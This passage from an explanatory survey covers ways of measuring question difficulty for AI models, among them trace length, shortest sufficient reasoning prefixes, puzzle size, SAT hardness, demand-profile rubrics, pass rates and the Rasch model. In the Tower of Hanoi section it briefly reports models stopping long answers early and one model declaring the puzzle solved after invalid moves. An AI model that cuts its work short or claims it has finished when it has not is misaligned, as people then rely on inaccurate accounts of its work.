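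log(length) = question effect + solver effect + β × correct

Length is measured in seconds for people and tokens for models, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The question effect accounts for some questions taking longer in general, and the solver effect accounts for some solvers taking longer in general, such as a wordy model. β then compares the lengths of right and wrong attempts at the same question.

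On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle (β = +0.24, on a log scale), while the failed traces of six models, pooled together, were about 31% longer than their successful ones (β = −0.27). The estimates for intuitive reasoning had the same signs, although the human difference was small enough to be chance.

Cortes did not follow this pattern. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both. In a joint analysis of the questions they shared, the models' successful attempts were shorter. But each model made only five to eight errors, so neither estimate for the models is strong evidence.

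The released data also contain only one attempt per model at each question, so the pooled result compares models that solved a question with other models that failed it. It cannot show that any one model writes more when it fails a question than when it solves the same question.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) used repeated attempts at each question and compared the length of every attempt with the average length of the correct ones. On questions that the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest near this average or slightly below it, and fell for attempts that were much longer or much shorter. Accuracy stayed high at nearly every length on easy questions and low on the hardest.

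Programming results suggest that long traces do not always mean failure. On the hard tasks in the study by Xue and colleagues, longer traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were associated with success, with a rank correlation of 0.79. However, there were only 14 hard tasks, and the correlation is across different tasks rather than attempts at the same one.

Suppose that on each of two questions, a model's correct attempts take 4,000 tokens and its failed attempts take 6,000. If it solves one question 90% of the time and the other 10%, its traces will average 4,200 tokens on the easier question and 5,800 on the harder one. Average length over many attempts would therefore rank the two correctly. A single attempt at each could reverse the ranking, because a failure on the easier question takes 6,000 tokens and a success on the harder one takes 4,000. If a reliable average needs many attempts,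 much of the saving in computation is lost, although the method still doesn't require an answer key.

Wang's results also make human response time harder to use as a standard. People took longer on average over the harder ARC puzzles, but some gave up quickly. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Where many people give up early, response time understates how hard a puzzle is, and so would any measure that matched it perfectly.

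Tokens also don't all represent the same kind of work. At comparable lengths, failed traces on ARC contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful ones, and failed traces on Cortes repeated more of their own wording. Length alone doesn't show whether a model is continuing one process for longer or has switched to another, so *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) examines signals inside the network.

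### Counting only the reasoning that was needed

If padding and failed detours distort trace length, one remedy is to leave them out. *Thinking Past the Answer*, published in June 2026, counts only the shortest prefix (opening part) of the trace from which the model already gives the correct answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a full trace, and a program divides it into N steps at the line breaks.
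2. The program takes every prefix in turn, starting with no steps at all, then the first step, then the first two, up to the whole trace.
3. After each prefix it adds a fixed phrase announcing that the solution has been found, which makes the model give a final answer at once.
4. It compares each of these forced answers with the answer key and stops at the first correct one.

If aᵢ is the forced answer after i steps and y is the correct answer, the difficulty κ is

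κ = the smallest i from 0 to N for which aᵢ = y

For an invented example, take the knockout tournament again and ask how many matches 64 players need to produce a champion. Suppose a model writes a four-step trace and gives these forced answers:

| Steps kept | Latest step | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 32 |
| 1 | Every match eliminates exactly one player | 63 |
| 2 | Everyone but the champion loses once: 64 − 1 = 63 | 63 |
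| 3 | Check by rounds: 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63 | 63 |
| 4 | A match for third place would add one more | 64 |

The trace is four steps long, but one step is enough, so κ = 1. The check in the third step lengthens the trace without changing κ. The fourth step turns a correct answer into a wrong one, which the paper calls harmful overthinking. This attempt would count as a failure in a pass rate but as an easy success under κ.

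The two lengths differ greatly in practice. The paper tested two language models on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column gives the average length of the shortest sufficient prefix.

| Model and test | Final accuracy | Accuracy if stopped at first correct answer | Steps written | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
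| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514.2 | 144.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177.1 | 30.9 |

Qwen3 wrote three times as much on AIME as on GPQA, although it needed about the same number of steps and reached about the same final accuracy on both. For this model, the full length exaggerates the difference between the tests. For InternS1, AIME is the harder test by full length, number of steps needed, and final accuracy.

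These averages can mislead because κ is undefined when no prefix leads to the right answer. In such cases, *Thinking Past the Answer* uses the full length of the trace instead. If the table follows that convention, unsolved questions could make up most of the values in the last column. InternS1 never reached the right answer on 27.8% of the AIME questions, and 27.8% of 514.2 steps is 143, almost all of its 144.9 average. The average would then mostly reflect how many questions the model never solved. κ also cannot rank the questions a model never solves, which are the hardest ones for it.

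Many easy questions tie at κ = 0 because the model answers them correctly without reasoning. The paper tested five models that take images as well as text, and they answered between 80% and 83% of a set of diagram questions correctly this way. Full trace length would still separate these questions, though perhaps only by how wordy the traces are.

A lucky guess can also make κ too low, because the rule accepts the first correct answer even if the next prefix gives a different one. A model that guessed independently among four options at every prefix would have a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten prefixes. The true risk is smaller because real forced answers are not independent. The paper reports that models abandoned a correct answer more often on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what pure guessing would produce. Still, the probability that a correct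 answer stayed correct fell to about 0.2 after roughly 100 further steps. A stricter rule could require several correct forced answers in a row.

Unlike plain trace length, κ requires an answer key and a forced answer after every step until one is correct, which can mean hundreds of extra answers for an unsolved competition problem. But it is fairly repeatable. With one model and one set of visual mathematics questions, the ranking stayed much the same when the researchers changed the random seed, the wording of the phrase that forces an answer, or the program that reads the answer, though the wording made the most difference.

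The value of κ still depends on the model. A model that had memorised the tournament answer would have a κ of 0 on that problem, while one that added up the rounds might need six steps or more. The models' rankings in *Thinking Past the Answer* correlated moderately well, so one model's ranking is some guide to the others', but each new model needs its own measurement.

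## Can difficulty be read off the problem itself?

Trace lengths and pass rates are available only after a model has attempted the question. Computer scientists can rate a problem without any attempts by using computational complexity theory, which describes how the work a problem requires grows with input size. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit multiplications, so twice as many digits means four times the work. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. By this standard the puzzle is harder, whichever computer runs the program.

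Complexity theory applies to families of problems as they grow, not to single questions, because a program can store the answer to any one question, as Hernández-Orallo pointed out. Growth rates also don't determine which of two particular problems takes more work. The work grows faster for the Tower of Hanoi than for long multiplication, but a three-disk tower takes only seven moves, while multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand takes 2,500 single-digit multiplications. Most benchmark questions don't even belong to a defined family. For example, nobody has specified what a competition geometry problem of twice the size would be.

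### Puzzles with a size setting

Puzzle generators avoid the problem by creating a family of instances from one set of rules. They can produce as many instances as the researcher wants, and a size setting n controls how much work each one takes. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used four such puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi has n disks, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. Checkers Jumping has a row of n red and n blue checkers that must swap places by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

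The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves for the Tower of Hanoi and (n + 1)² − 1 for Checkers Jumping:

| Size n | Tower of Hanoi | Checkers Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 moves | 15 moves |
| 5 | 31 moves | 35 moves |
| 8 | 255 moves | 80 moves |
| 10 | 1,023 moves | 120 moves |

Size therefore ranks instances of one puzzle but doesn't put different puzzles on a common scale. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) adds that worst-case solution length in Blocks World grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, and that River Crossing has no single formula for solution length because it also depends on the boat. The paper argues that what a model can learn also depends on how many moves are possible at each turn and how local their effects are.

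Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. The reasoning models' traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near that size, even though most of the token allowance was unused. Trace length would therefore rank some of the largest puzzles as easier than medium ones.

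The collapse may look sharper than it is because accuracy is plotted against the number of disks, and each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model gets each Hanoi move right 99% of the time, independently. The pⁿ formula for a chain of steps then predicts 73% success with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine, even though the model's reliability per move never changes. Raising that reliability to 99.9% delays the same decline by only about three disks. This calculation doesn't explain why the traces became shorter.

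### The dispute over the collapse

Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the failures came mainly from the experiment's design. The most damaging objection concerns River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, but six or more pairs cannot all cross with that boat, so a score of zero on those versions shows nothing about their difficulty. The error doesn't affect the other three puzzles.

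Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Most models collapsed before nine disks, and eight need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges the gap and suggests that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, citing someone else's replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid a long answer. If this is common, the collapse partly measures models' tendency to cut long lists short.

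Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so in under 5,000 tokens and with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure. Listing all 32,767 moves directly would take over 300,000 tokens. The same puzzle at the same size can therefore be easy or impossible depending on what counts as an answer. The program is a textbook exercise that the models have probably seen many times, so their success doesn't show that they could find the method themselves or carry it out by hand.

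The instructions also affect how hard a problem is. In Blocks World, the prompt required the shortest possible solution, while the grader accepted any valid one. Finding a reasonably short solution takes time proportional to the number of blocks, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large instances. A model that followed the prompt was therefore attempting a much harder problem than the one the researchers graded. Lawsen's broader criticism is that the minimum number of moves mixes the work of carrying out moves with the difficulty of choosing them. Each Hanoi move follows from a fixed rule, whereas a Blocks World solver must choose among many possible moves at every turn.

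Later studies have separated some of these factors. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size, and stopped at eight disks to keep token limits from affecting the result. *LEAD* (2026) put the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping in the prompt, so the models only had to execute it. In one condition, they were given only the current position and produced a single move. Small models still make mistakes in long solutions. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, without extended reasoning, attempted the seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves. The model's first 22 moves were correct. It then tried to put disk 5 on disk 3, which is not allowed, continued with invalid moves, and stated after move 63 that the puzzle was finished.

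The size at which a model collapses also changes quickly between model generations. GPT-5's running total of 2,176 numbers involves more steps than the 2,047 moves needed for an 11-disk tower. Addition is a different task, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the sizes reported in June 2025 reflect the models of that time more than the puzzles.

### Hard for a solver and hard for a model

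Size at least ranks the instances of a single puzzle by difficulty. A more demanding test of structural difficulty keeps the size the same, varies how much work the problem takes, and checks whether models' performance changes. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) does this with satisfiability problems, a standard subject in complexity theory. Each problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on true-or-false variables. A clause such as "A or B" is met if at least one of its parts is true. The solver has to decide whether some choice of values meets every clause. For example, "A or B", "not A or B" and "not B" can't all hold, so a formula made of these three clauses is unsatisfiable.

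Clause density is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables, 1.5 in this example. Formulas with few clauses per variable usually have a solution, and those with many usually have none. In between, random formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, and solving programs typically have the most trouble near the switch. Several earlier studies found that language models also fail more often there. But density can be calculated directly from the formula, without any search, so those results don't show whether the models' failures follow the density or the amount of search.

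Verma separated the two with formulas built from networks of points and lines. Each line is a variable that can be on or off, and each point has a label that requires an odd or even number of its lines to be on. Every line touches two points, so the counts of lines that are on at each point must add up to an even number. If the labels require an odd total, the formula is unsatisfiable. One family of formulas uses ladder-shaped networks, and the other uses expanders, which are networks so well connected that no large part is easy to separate from the rest. In both families, nearly every point has three lines and contributes four clauses, so the density is about 2.67.

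The expanders are much harder for Glucose, a widely used solver. Glucose tries out values, runs into contradictions and learns a new clause from each one, so the number of contradictions measures its work. At about 60 variables, the median was 5,550 contradictions for expanders and 117 for ladders, and the averages differed 51-fold. The expanders were also harder for five other solvers of the same type. The difference has a theoretical basis too, because in resolution, the proof system underlying these solvers, the shortest proofs grow exponentially for expanders but much more slowly for ladders. A method that added up the labels would solve both families immediately, so even this gap depends on the solver's method.

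Three language models then judged 60 formulas from each of these families and from each of two random families, stating only whether each formula was satisfiable. A missing answer counted as wrong.

| Formulas | Right answer | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders (easy for Glucose) | Unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expanders (hard for Glucose) | Unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |
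| Dense random | Unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Sparse random | Satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |

If formulas that are harder for Glucose were also harder for the models, the models would do better on ladders. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 points and Mistral by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32 (all three from unrounded figures). The combined gap was 1.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. No model met the conditions Verma had set in advance for a real effect. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the ones the models answered correctly took Glucose slightly more work than the ones they got wrong, the opposite of the prediction.

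Density was no better as a general predictor of difficulty. The dense random formulas were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose, yet Llama 4 and Mistral got almost all of them wrong. Their errors are consistent with density making formulas hard for models, but Llama 3.3 did worse on the less dense expanders.

Most of the accuracies on unsatisfiable formulas are below the 50% that a coin flip would score. On the random formulas, Llama 4 scored exactly what it would have by always answering "satisfiable". Some of the differences between families may therefore reflect what prompts a model to give one answer or the other, with little reasoning about the formula.

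Formulas that state the pigeonhole problem are unsatisfiable because n + 1 pigeons can't each have one of n holes to themselves. Verma took five of these formulas in their standard form and made 15 disguised versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and their parts, which changes neither the answer nor the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% on the originals to 7% on the disguised versions. Llama 4, which was wrong on all five originals, hardly changed. Llama 3.3 may have recognised the usual layout of a famous problem. This explanation is supported by its errors on satisfiable look-alikes, 19% of which it called unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of matched random formulas.

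Reasoning length didn't track how much work the solver did either. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, excluding attempts that reached the limit. On the dense random formulas, every attempt that produced an answer reached the limit. With double the limit and larger formulas, the difference between expanders and ladders was no longer reliable.

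The experiment covers less than the paper's title suggests. None of the three models in the main comparison is a specialised reasoning model, and Verma excluded a fourth because it gave no answer to 78% of the formulas. Verma also tested the models only on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because their accuracy fell too low on larger ones. At about that size, Glucose's work differed only three- to fourfold between the families, far less than 51-fold, and a larger difference might have had a clearer effect. The models also did not have to support their verdicts, so a correct one may be a guess. Verma concludes that hardness in the classical sense belongs to an "instance–solver pair", and that anyone who uses it to rank questions for language models should first show that it transfers.

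### The same plan under different names

Names can also matter when a model has to produce a complete solution. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) studied planning problems, which specify a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions. They defined structural difficulty as the number of actions in the shortest plan. They used a search program to find these plans and left out any problem it could not solve within 12 actions and a fixed amount of search.

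A decades-old shortcut estimates this length without solving the problem. It assumes that actions never undo anything, so a block someone picks up still counts as being on the table, and adds up the number of actions each part of the goal would then take. Across three kinds of problem, its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true length, compared with 0.80 for the number of unmet goals, 0.66 for the number of objects, and only 0.40 for a neural network the researchers had designed for the purpose. The structural side of difficulty is therefore easy to estimate for short plans like these.

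Debnath and colleagues then changed only the vocabulary of Blocksworld, a version of the block puzzle. A model normally reads facts such as "clear a" and "on a b". The researchers replaced a growing share of these words with uninformative ones, leaving the possible actions and best plans the same. A language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the normal words to 40.0% when all of them were replaced. The model never refused to answer, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible in the current state.

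Because the structure was identical, no structural measure could have predicted this drop. Such measures can still be useful within one vocabulary. If new names made every problem harder by a similar amount, the problems would keep their order. Structural rankings are less reliable on a mixed benchmark, where some questions use familiar terms and others don't, because they don't account for that difference.

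### Rating what a question demands

Most benchmark questions have neither a size setting nor a shortest plan that a program can compute. Zhou and colleagues developed ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that applies to almost any text question. It rates a question on 18 scales, each with a written rubric that defines its levels. The scores form a demand profile, which shows the skills and knowledge the question requires.

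Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover other things that make questions hard. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before, and volume is how long a competent person would need to answer it. Ten simple additions marked as one question have a higher volume than a single addition but need no more mathematical ability. A nineteenth score measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

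Levels start at 0, for no demand, and the top category is currently "5 or above". *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives examples for spatial reasoning. Copying text from one document to another is level 0, picturing where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. For most fields of knowledge, levels 1 to 5 run from elementary school to graduate study.

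A language model reads the question and a rubric with three examples for each level, then chooses the level that fits best. GPT-4o did this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing about 290,000 ratings. The profiles help explain some test results. For example, one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Zhou and colleagues found that the easy half mostly requires level 3 in logical and quantitative reasoning, while much more of the hard half requires level 4. Level 4 was roughly the limit of the model's ability, so a modest rise in demand caused a large fall in accuracy.

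Zhou and colleagues calculate a model's ability on each scale from that model's results alone. They keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences, based on about 3,800 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, this percentage would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability, would stay the same.

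This method treats the scales separately, which creates some errors. Suppose a question needs level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science, and a model has abilities of 6 and 1. The model will probably fail because of the science, but as *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* explains, the failure also counts against its mathematics score. The method also treats a question at level 5 on every scale like one at level 5 on a single scale. The set has no questions rated above 5, while the strongest models now have abilities above 5 on every scale, so their scores depend on how the curve continues beyond the available questions.

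### Predicting success on new questions

With both profiles, a user can estimate whether a model will solve a question before it tries. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure, because the second ability is two levels too low. A simple formula turns each difference into a probability,

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

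and combines the results. Here the four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their geometric mean, one of the averages that the researchers tried, is 52%, so the formula sees an even chance where the verbal argument sees failure. An average lets strong abilities make up for a missing one, which is not always possible.

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small statistical model for each of 15 language models, with the 19 scores as its only input. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table compares using all 19 scores with using only atypicality, volume and guessability, and with using GPT-4o's single rating of each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. The figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models.

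| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 scores | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One difficulty rating from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A Llama model trained on the text of the questions did as well as the demand profiles on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks. The profiles therefore capture something that carries over to unfamiliar material. However, their advantage over the single rating shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks, which are the most realistic test. Predictions for reasoning models worsened most on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in their collection, which has few very hard questions and lacks many combinations of demands. The three scores in the second row also predict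 well, which suggests that familiarity, length and answer format account for much of what makes existing benchmarks hard.

### Do the scales depend on a solver?

Zhou and colleagues say that their levels are independent of the models under test. This is true in one important sense, because adding a new model to the study doesn't change any question's level. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, see this independence as one of the main advantages of rubrics that language models can apply.

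A language model still assigns the levels, and its own limits could affect them. Five people rated a sample of questions and reached a consensus on each. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good, GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86. Another large model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.83, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.74. When DeepSeek-V3 supplied the levels, predictions were almost as accurate as with GPT-4o, at 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, they fell to 0.80 and 0.71. The scales therefore require a capable model as annotator, but the choice among capable models matters little.

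GPT-4o was both the annotator and one of the models tested, so it might rate questions as hard because it tends to get them wrong. It was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks, but it remained so when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating. Its disagreements with the human consensus were also almost unrelated to its failures overall. Individual ratings can still be far off. For a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters decided that no knowledge of applied sciences was needed, while GPT-4o chose level 4.

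The levels depend partly on people. Volume is based on the time a competent person needs, and the knowledge levels follow the stages of schooling. In general, level l is supposed to mean that at least one of 10ˡ people has more than a 95% chance of answering correctly, taken as a group. At level 3, if people answer independently, only about three in 1,000 need to be able to solve the question. But level 3 in most fields means high-school knowledge, which surely more than three in 1,000 people have. The annotator only compares questions with descriptions, and nobody tests 1,000 people. A follow-up project has tried to tie the levels to the world population, but *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes that extrapolation as too fragile to use.

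A property that people barely notice can therefore be missing from the scales even if it greatly affects a model's performance. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two similar wordings of a question would usually get the same levels even if a model answers only one of them correctly. Llama 3.3's reaction to renamed variables is an extreme case. Other influences don't fit scales on which more ability is always better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied tendencies such as risk aversion, where a model can fail by being too cautious or too reckless. They predicted success better from abilities and these tendencies together than from abilities alone.

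Even perfect demand profiles would not put questions in a single order of difficulty. Suppose one question needs level 4 in logic and level 2 in history, and another needs the reverse. Which one is harder depends on whether the model is stronger in logic or in history. The demands that best predict success also differ between families of models. Logical reasoning was the second most informative of the 19 scores for the Llama models, but it was not among the top ten for the small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

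## How is difficulty calculated from models' right and wrong answers?

Researchers can also calculate difficulty by having models attempt a set of questions, marking the answers, and treating the questions with the most failures as the hardest. This requires an answer key and a good deal of computation, but researchers don't need to examine the questions or have a theory of what makes them hard.

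### One model's pass rate

The simplest version uses a single model's pass rate. The true pass rate p is the share the model would get right over an unlimited number of attempts. An estimate from k attempts typically misses p by the standard error,

√(p(1 − p)/k)

For p = 0.5, the standard error is 18 percentage points with 8 attempts and 6 with 64. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. The error is smaller when p is near 0 or 1, but a score of zero can still mislead. If the true pass rate is 5%, there is a 66% chance that all eight attempts fail and the question looks impossible.

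*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) calculates how often a few attempts put a problem in the wrong group. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem gets at least three out of four attempts right 31% of the time, and at least six out of eight 14% of the time. Bulut also had two small models continue from unfinished solutions to mathematics problems. In 148 cases, one to three of the first four attempts succeeded. After four more attempts, 55 cases had at most two successes in eight, 38 had at least six, and 55 had three to five. A given model therefore solves many problems only some of the time, and a few attempts cannot place these problems accurately.

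A pass rate also depends on how the researcher runs the model. Bulut tested the same two models with limits from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens per attempt, leaving out the problems that each could solve almost at once. As the limit increased, the share of problems that Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4's share stayed between 10% and 12%. At the lowest limit, Ministral-3's pass rates were all zero, so they could not be used to tell harder problems from easier ones.

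Wording also affects whether a model answers correctly. Bao and colleagues describe a competition question that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in its original form. They then presented it in seven other ways that kept the meaning, such as putting the equation before the question or translating the text into Chinese. The model answered two versions correctly and three incorrectly, and gave no readable answer to the other two. Pass rates also depend on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. A low temperature makes attempts more alike and pushes pass rates towards 0 or 100%. Sun and colleagues ran each of their models at its recommended temperature, which ranged from 0.6 to 1.0.

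### Predicting the next attempt

Despite this noise, a pass rate predicts the same model's other attempts well. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 91,573 problems was correct, using the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. Although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt, the prediction reached an AUROC of 0.873. AUROC is how often a random success ranks above a random failure, with 0.5 for guessing, and Zhou and colleagues used it to judge their predictions from demand profiles. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each by a Llama model, the AUROC was 0.917.

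The method reads neither the question nor the reasoning trace, yet 0.873 falls within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that other researchers have reported for methods that examine signals inside the model as it reasons. Those methods may mostly be detecting which problems are hard. Bulut shows why with a formula that splits the comparisons between successes and failures into two kinds:

AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

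Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. If a test includes only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and a method can score highly without detecting how an attempt is going.

Bulut rebuilt one of these methods, which reads a model's internal state after four tokens. The method scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 at separating good from bad attempts at the same problem. Later checks found some information about individual attempts, mostly in three of the 22 problems that had enough failures to analyse. These results come from small models and public collections of mathematics solutions, so other signals or larger models may do better. They suggest that anyone who claims to predict success from a trace should first compare the prediction with a plain pass rate.

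### The failure share in a group of models

A question's pass rate on one model may be a poor guide to its difficulty for another, so many researchers measure difficulty as the share of models in a reference group that get the question wrong. Bao and colleagues used eight models, so this share can take only nine values, and many questions in a set of 500 are tied. When they study how well one model's behaviour predicts difficulty, they leave that model out of the calculation, because its own failures would otherwise raise the difficulty that its behaviour is supposed to predict.

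The failure share depends on which models are in the group. A question that two of eight models fail has a difficulty of 25%. If eight weak models join and all fail it, the figure rises to 63%. The shares are also hard to compare when different models attempt different questions. If half of a strong group fails one question and half of a weak group fails another, both questions have a difficulty of 50%, but the first is probably harder.

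### The probability of the right answer

Marking an answer right or wrong doesn't show how close the model came. Many models assign a probability to each possible next token, so for a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probability p of the correct option. The surprisal of that option, in bits, is −log₂ p. It is 0.32 bits when p is 80% and 3.32 bits when p is 10%.

Minimum description length uses this measure to calculate how many bits it would take to send a dataset's right answers to someone who had the questions and the same learning method. A researcher trains a model on a growing share of the dataset, records at each stage the bits needed to encode right answers the model has not yet trained on, and adds them up. To score one question, a researcher can average the bits needed for its answer over models trained on different amounts of data. A question counts as hard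 if its answer still takes many bits to encode after a lot of training.

Pointwise V-information compares two versions of a model, one trained with the questions and one trained with the questions left blank:

PVI = log₂ p(answer | question) − log₂ p(answer | blank)

The "V" stands for the family of models that may be used. Suppose the blank version gives each of four options 25%. If the version that reads the question gives the right answer 80%, the PVI is 1.68 bits, and the question is easy. If it gives the right answer only 10%, the PVI is −1.32 bits, so reading the question made the right answer look less likely. Unlike a measure based only on the right answer's probability, PVI doesn't rate a question as easier because the model could have guessed the answer from how common it is.

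Measures based on token probabilities suit models that answer immediately. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that some developers don't reveal these probabilities, and that reasoning models write a trace first, so the probability of the answer isn't directly available. They propose a way to combine probabilities from some models with right-or-wrong marks from others. In their simulations, adding a model with probabilities improved the difficulty estimates more than adding a model with marks alone. The method assumes that both kinds of data measure the same thing, but a model's probability for an option when it must answer at once may be quite different from its chance of success after reasoning.

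### The Rasch model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of solvers from the same table of results. The simplest is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for tests taken by people.

Its starting point is the odds of success, P/(1 − P). Suppose that a solver has a strength S, a question has a resistance R, and the odds of success are S/R. A solver with twice the strength then has twice the odds on every question. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

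ln(P/(1 − P)) = ln S − ln R

If ln S is the solver's ability and ln R is the question's difficulty, solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A solver with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore set by convention, for example by making the average difficulty 0.

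A computer can fit the model to a table of results by repeating three steps:

1. Hold the difficulties fixed, and adjust each solver's ability until the expected number of correct answers matches the actual number.
2. Hold the abilities fixed, and adjust each question's difficulty in the same way.
3. Shift the scale back to its zero point, and start again unless the numbers have stopped changing.

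Because of step 2, if every model attempts every question equally often, questions with fewer correct answers always come out as more difficult, so the Rasch model ranks the questions exactly as the failure share does. Sun and colleagues argue for IRT because they think difficulty should depend on which models fail as well as on how many, but the plain Rasch model's ranking takes into account which models fail only when some results are missing.

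It does change how far apart questions are in difficulty. For a group of equally able models, a rise from 50% to 60% in the share that fail a question adds 0.4 units of difficulty, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 units. It also gives a probability that a model will answer a question correctly when nobody has tested that model on that question.

Statisticians disagree about how to handle the models' abilities. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, assume that abilities follow a bell curve and average over it. If they estimated every ability together with the difficulties, each additional model would add another unknown, so the difficulty estimates might not converge on the true values even with unlimited models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimates each ability directly, and argues that a bell curve is a poor assumption because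 language models' abilities can be lopsided or form clusters. The bias from direct estimation shrinks as the number of questions grows, so the method is safer on a benchmark with thousands of questions than on a competition with 30.

### Discrimination and guessing

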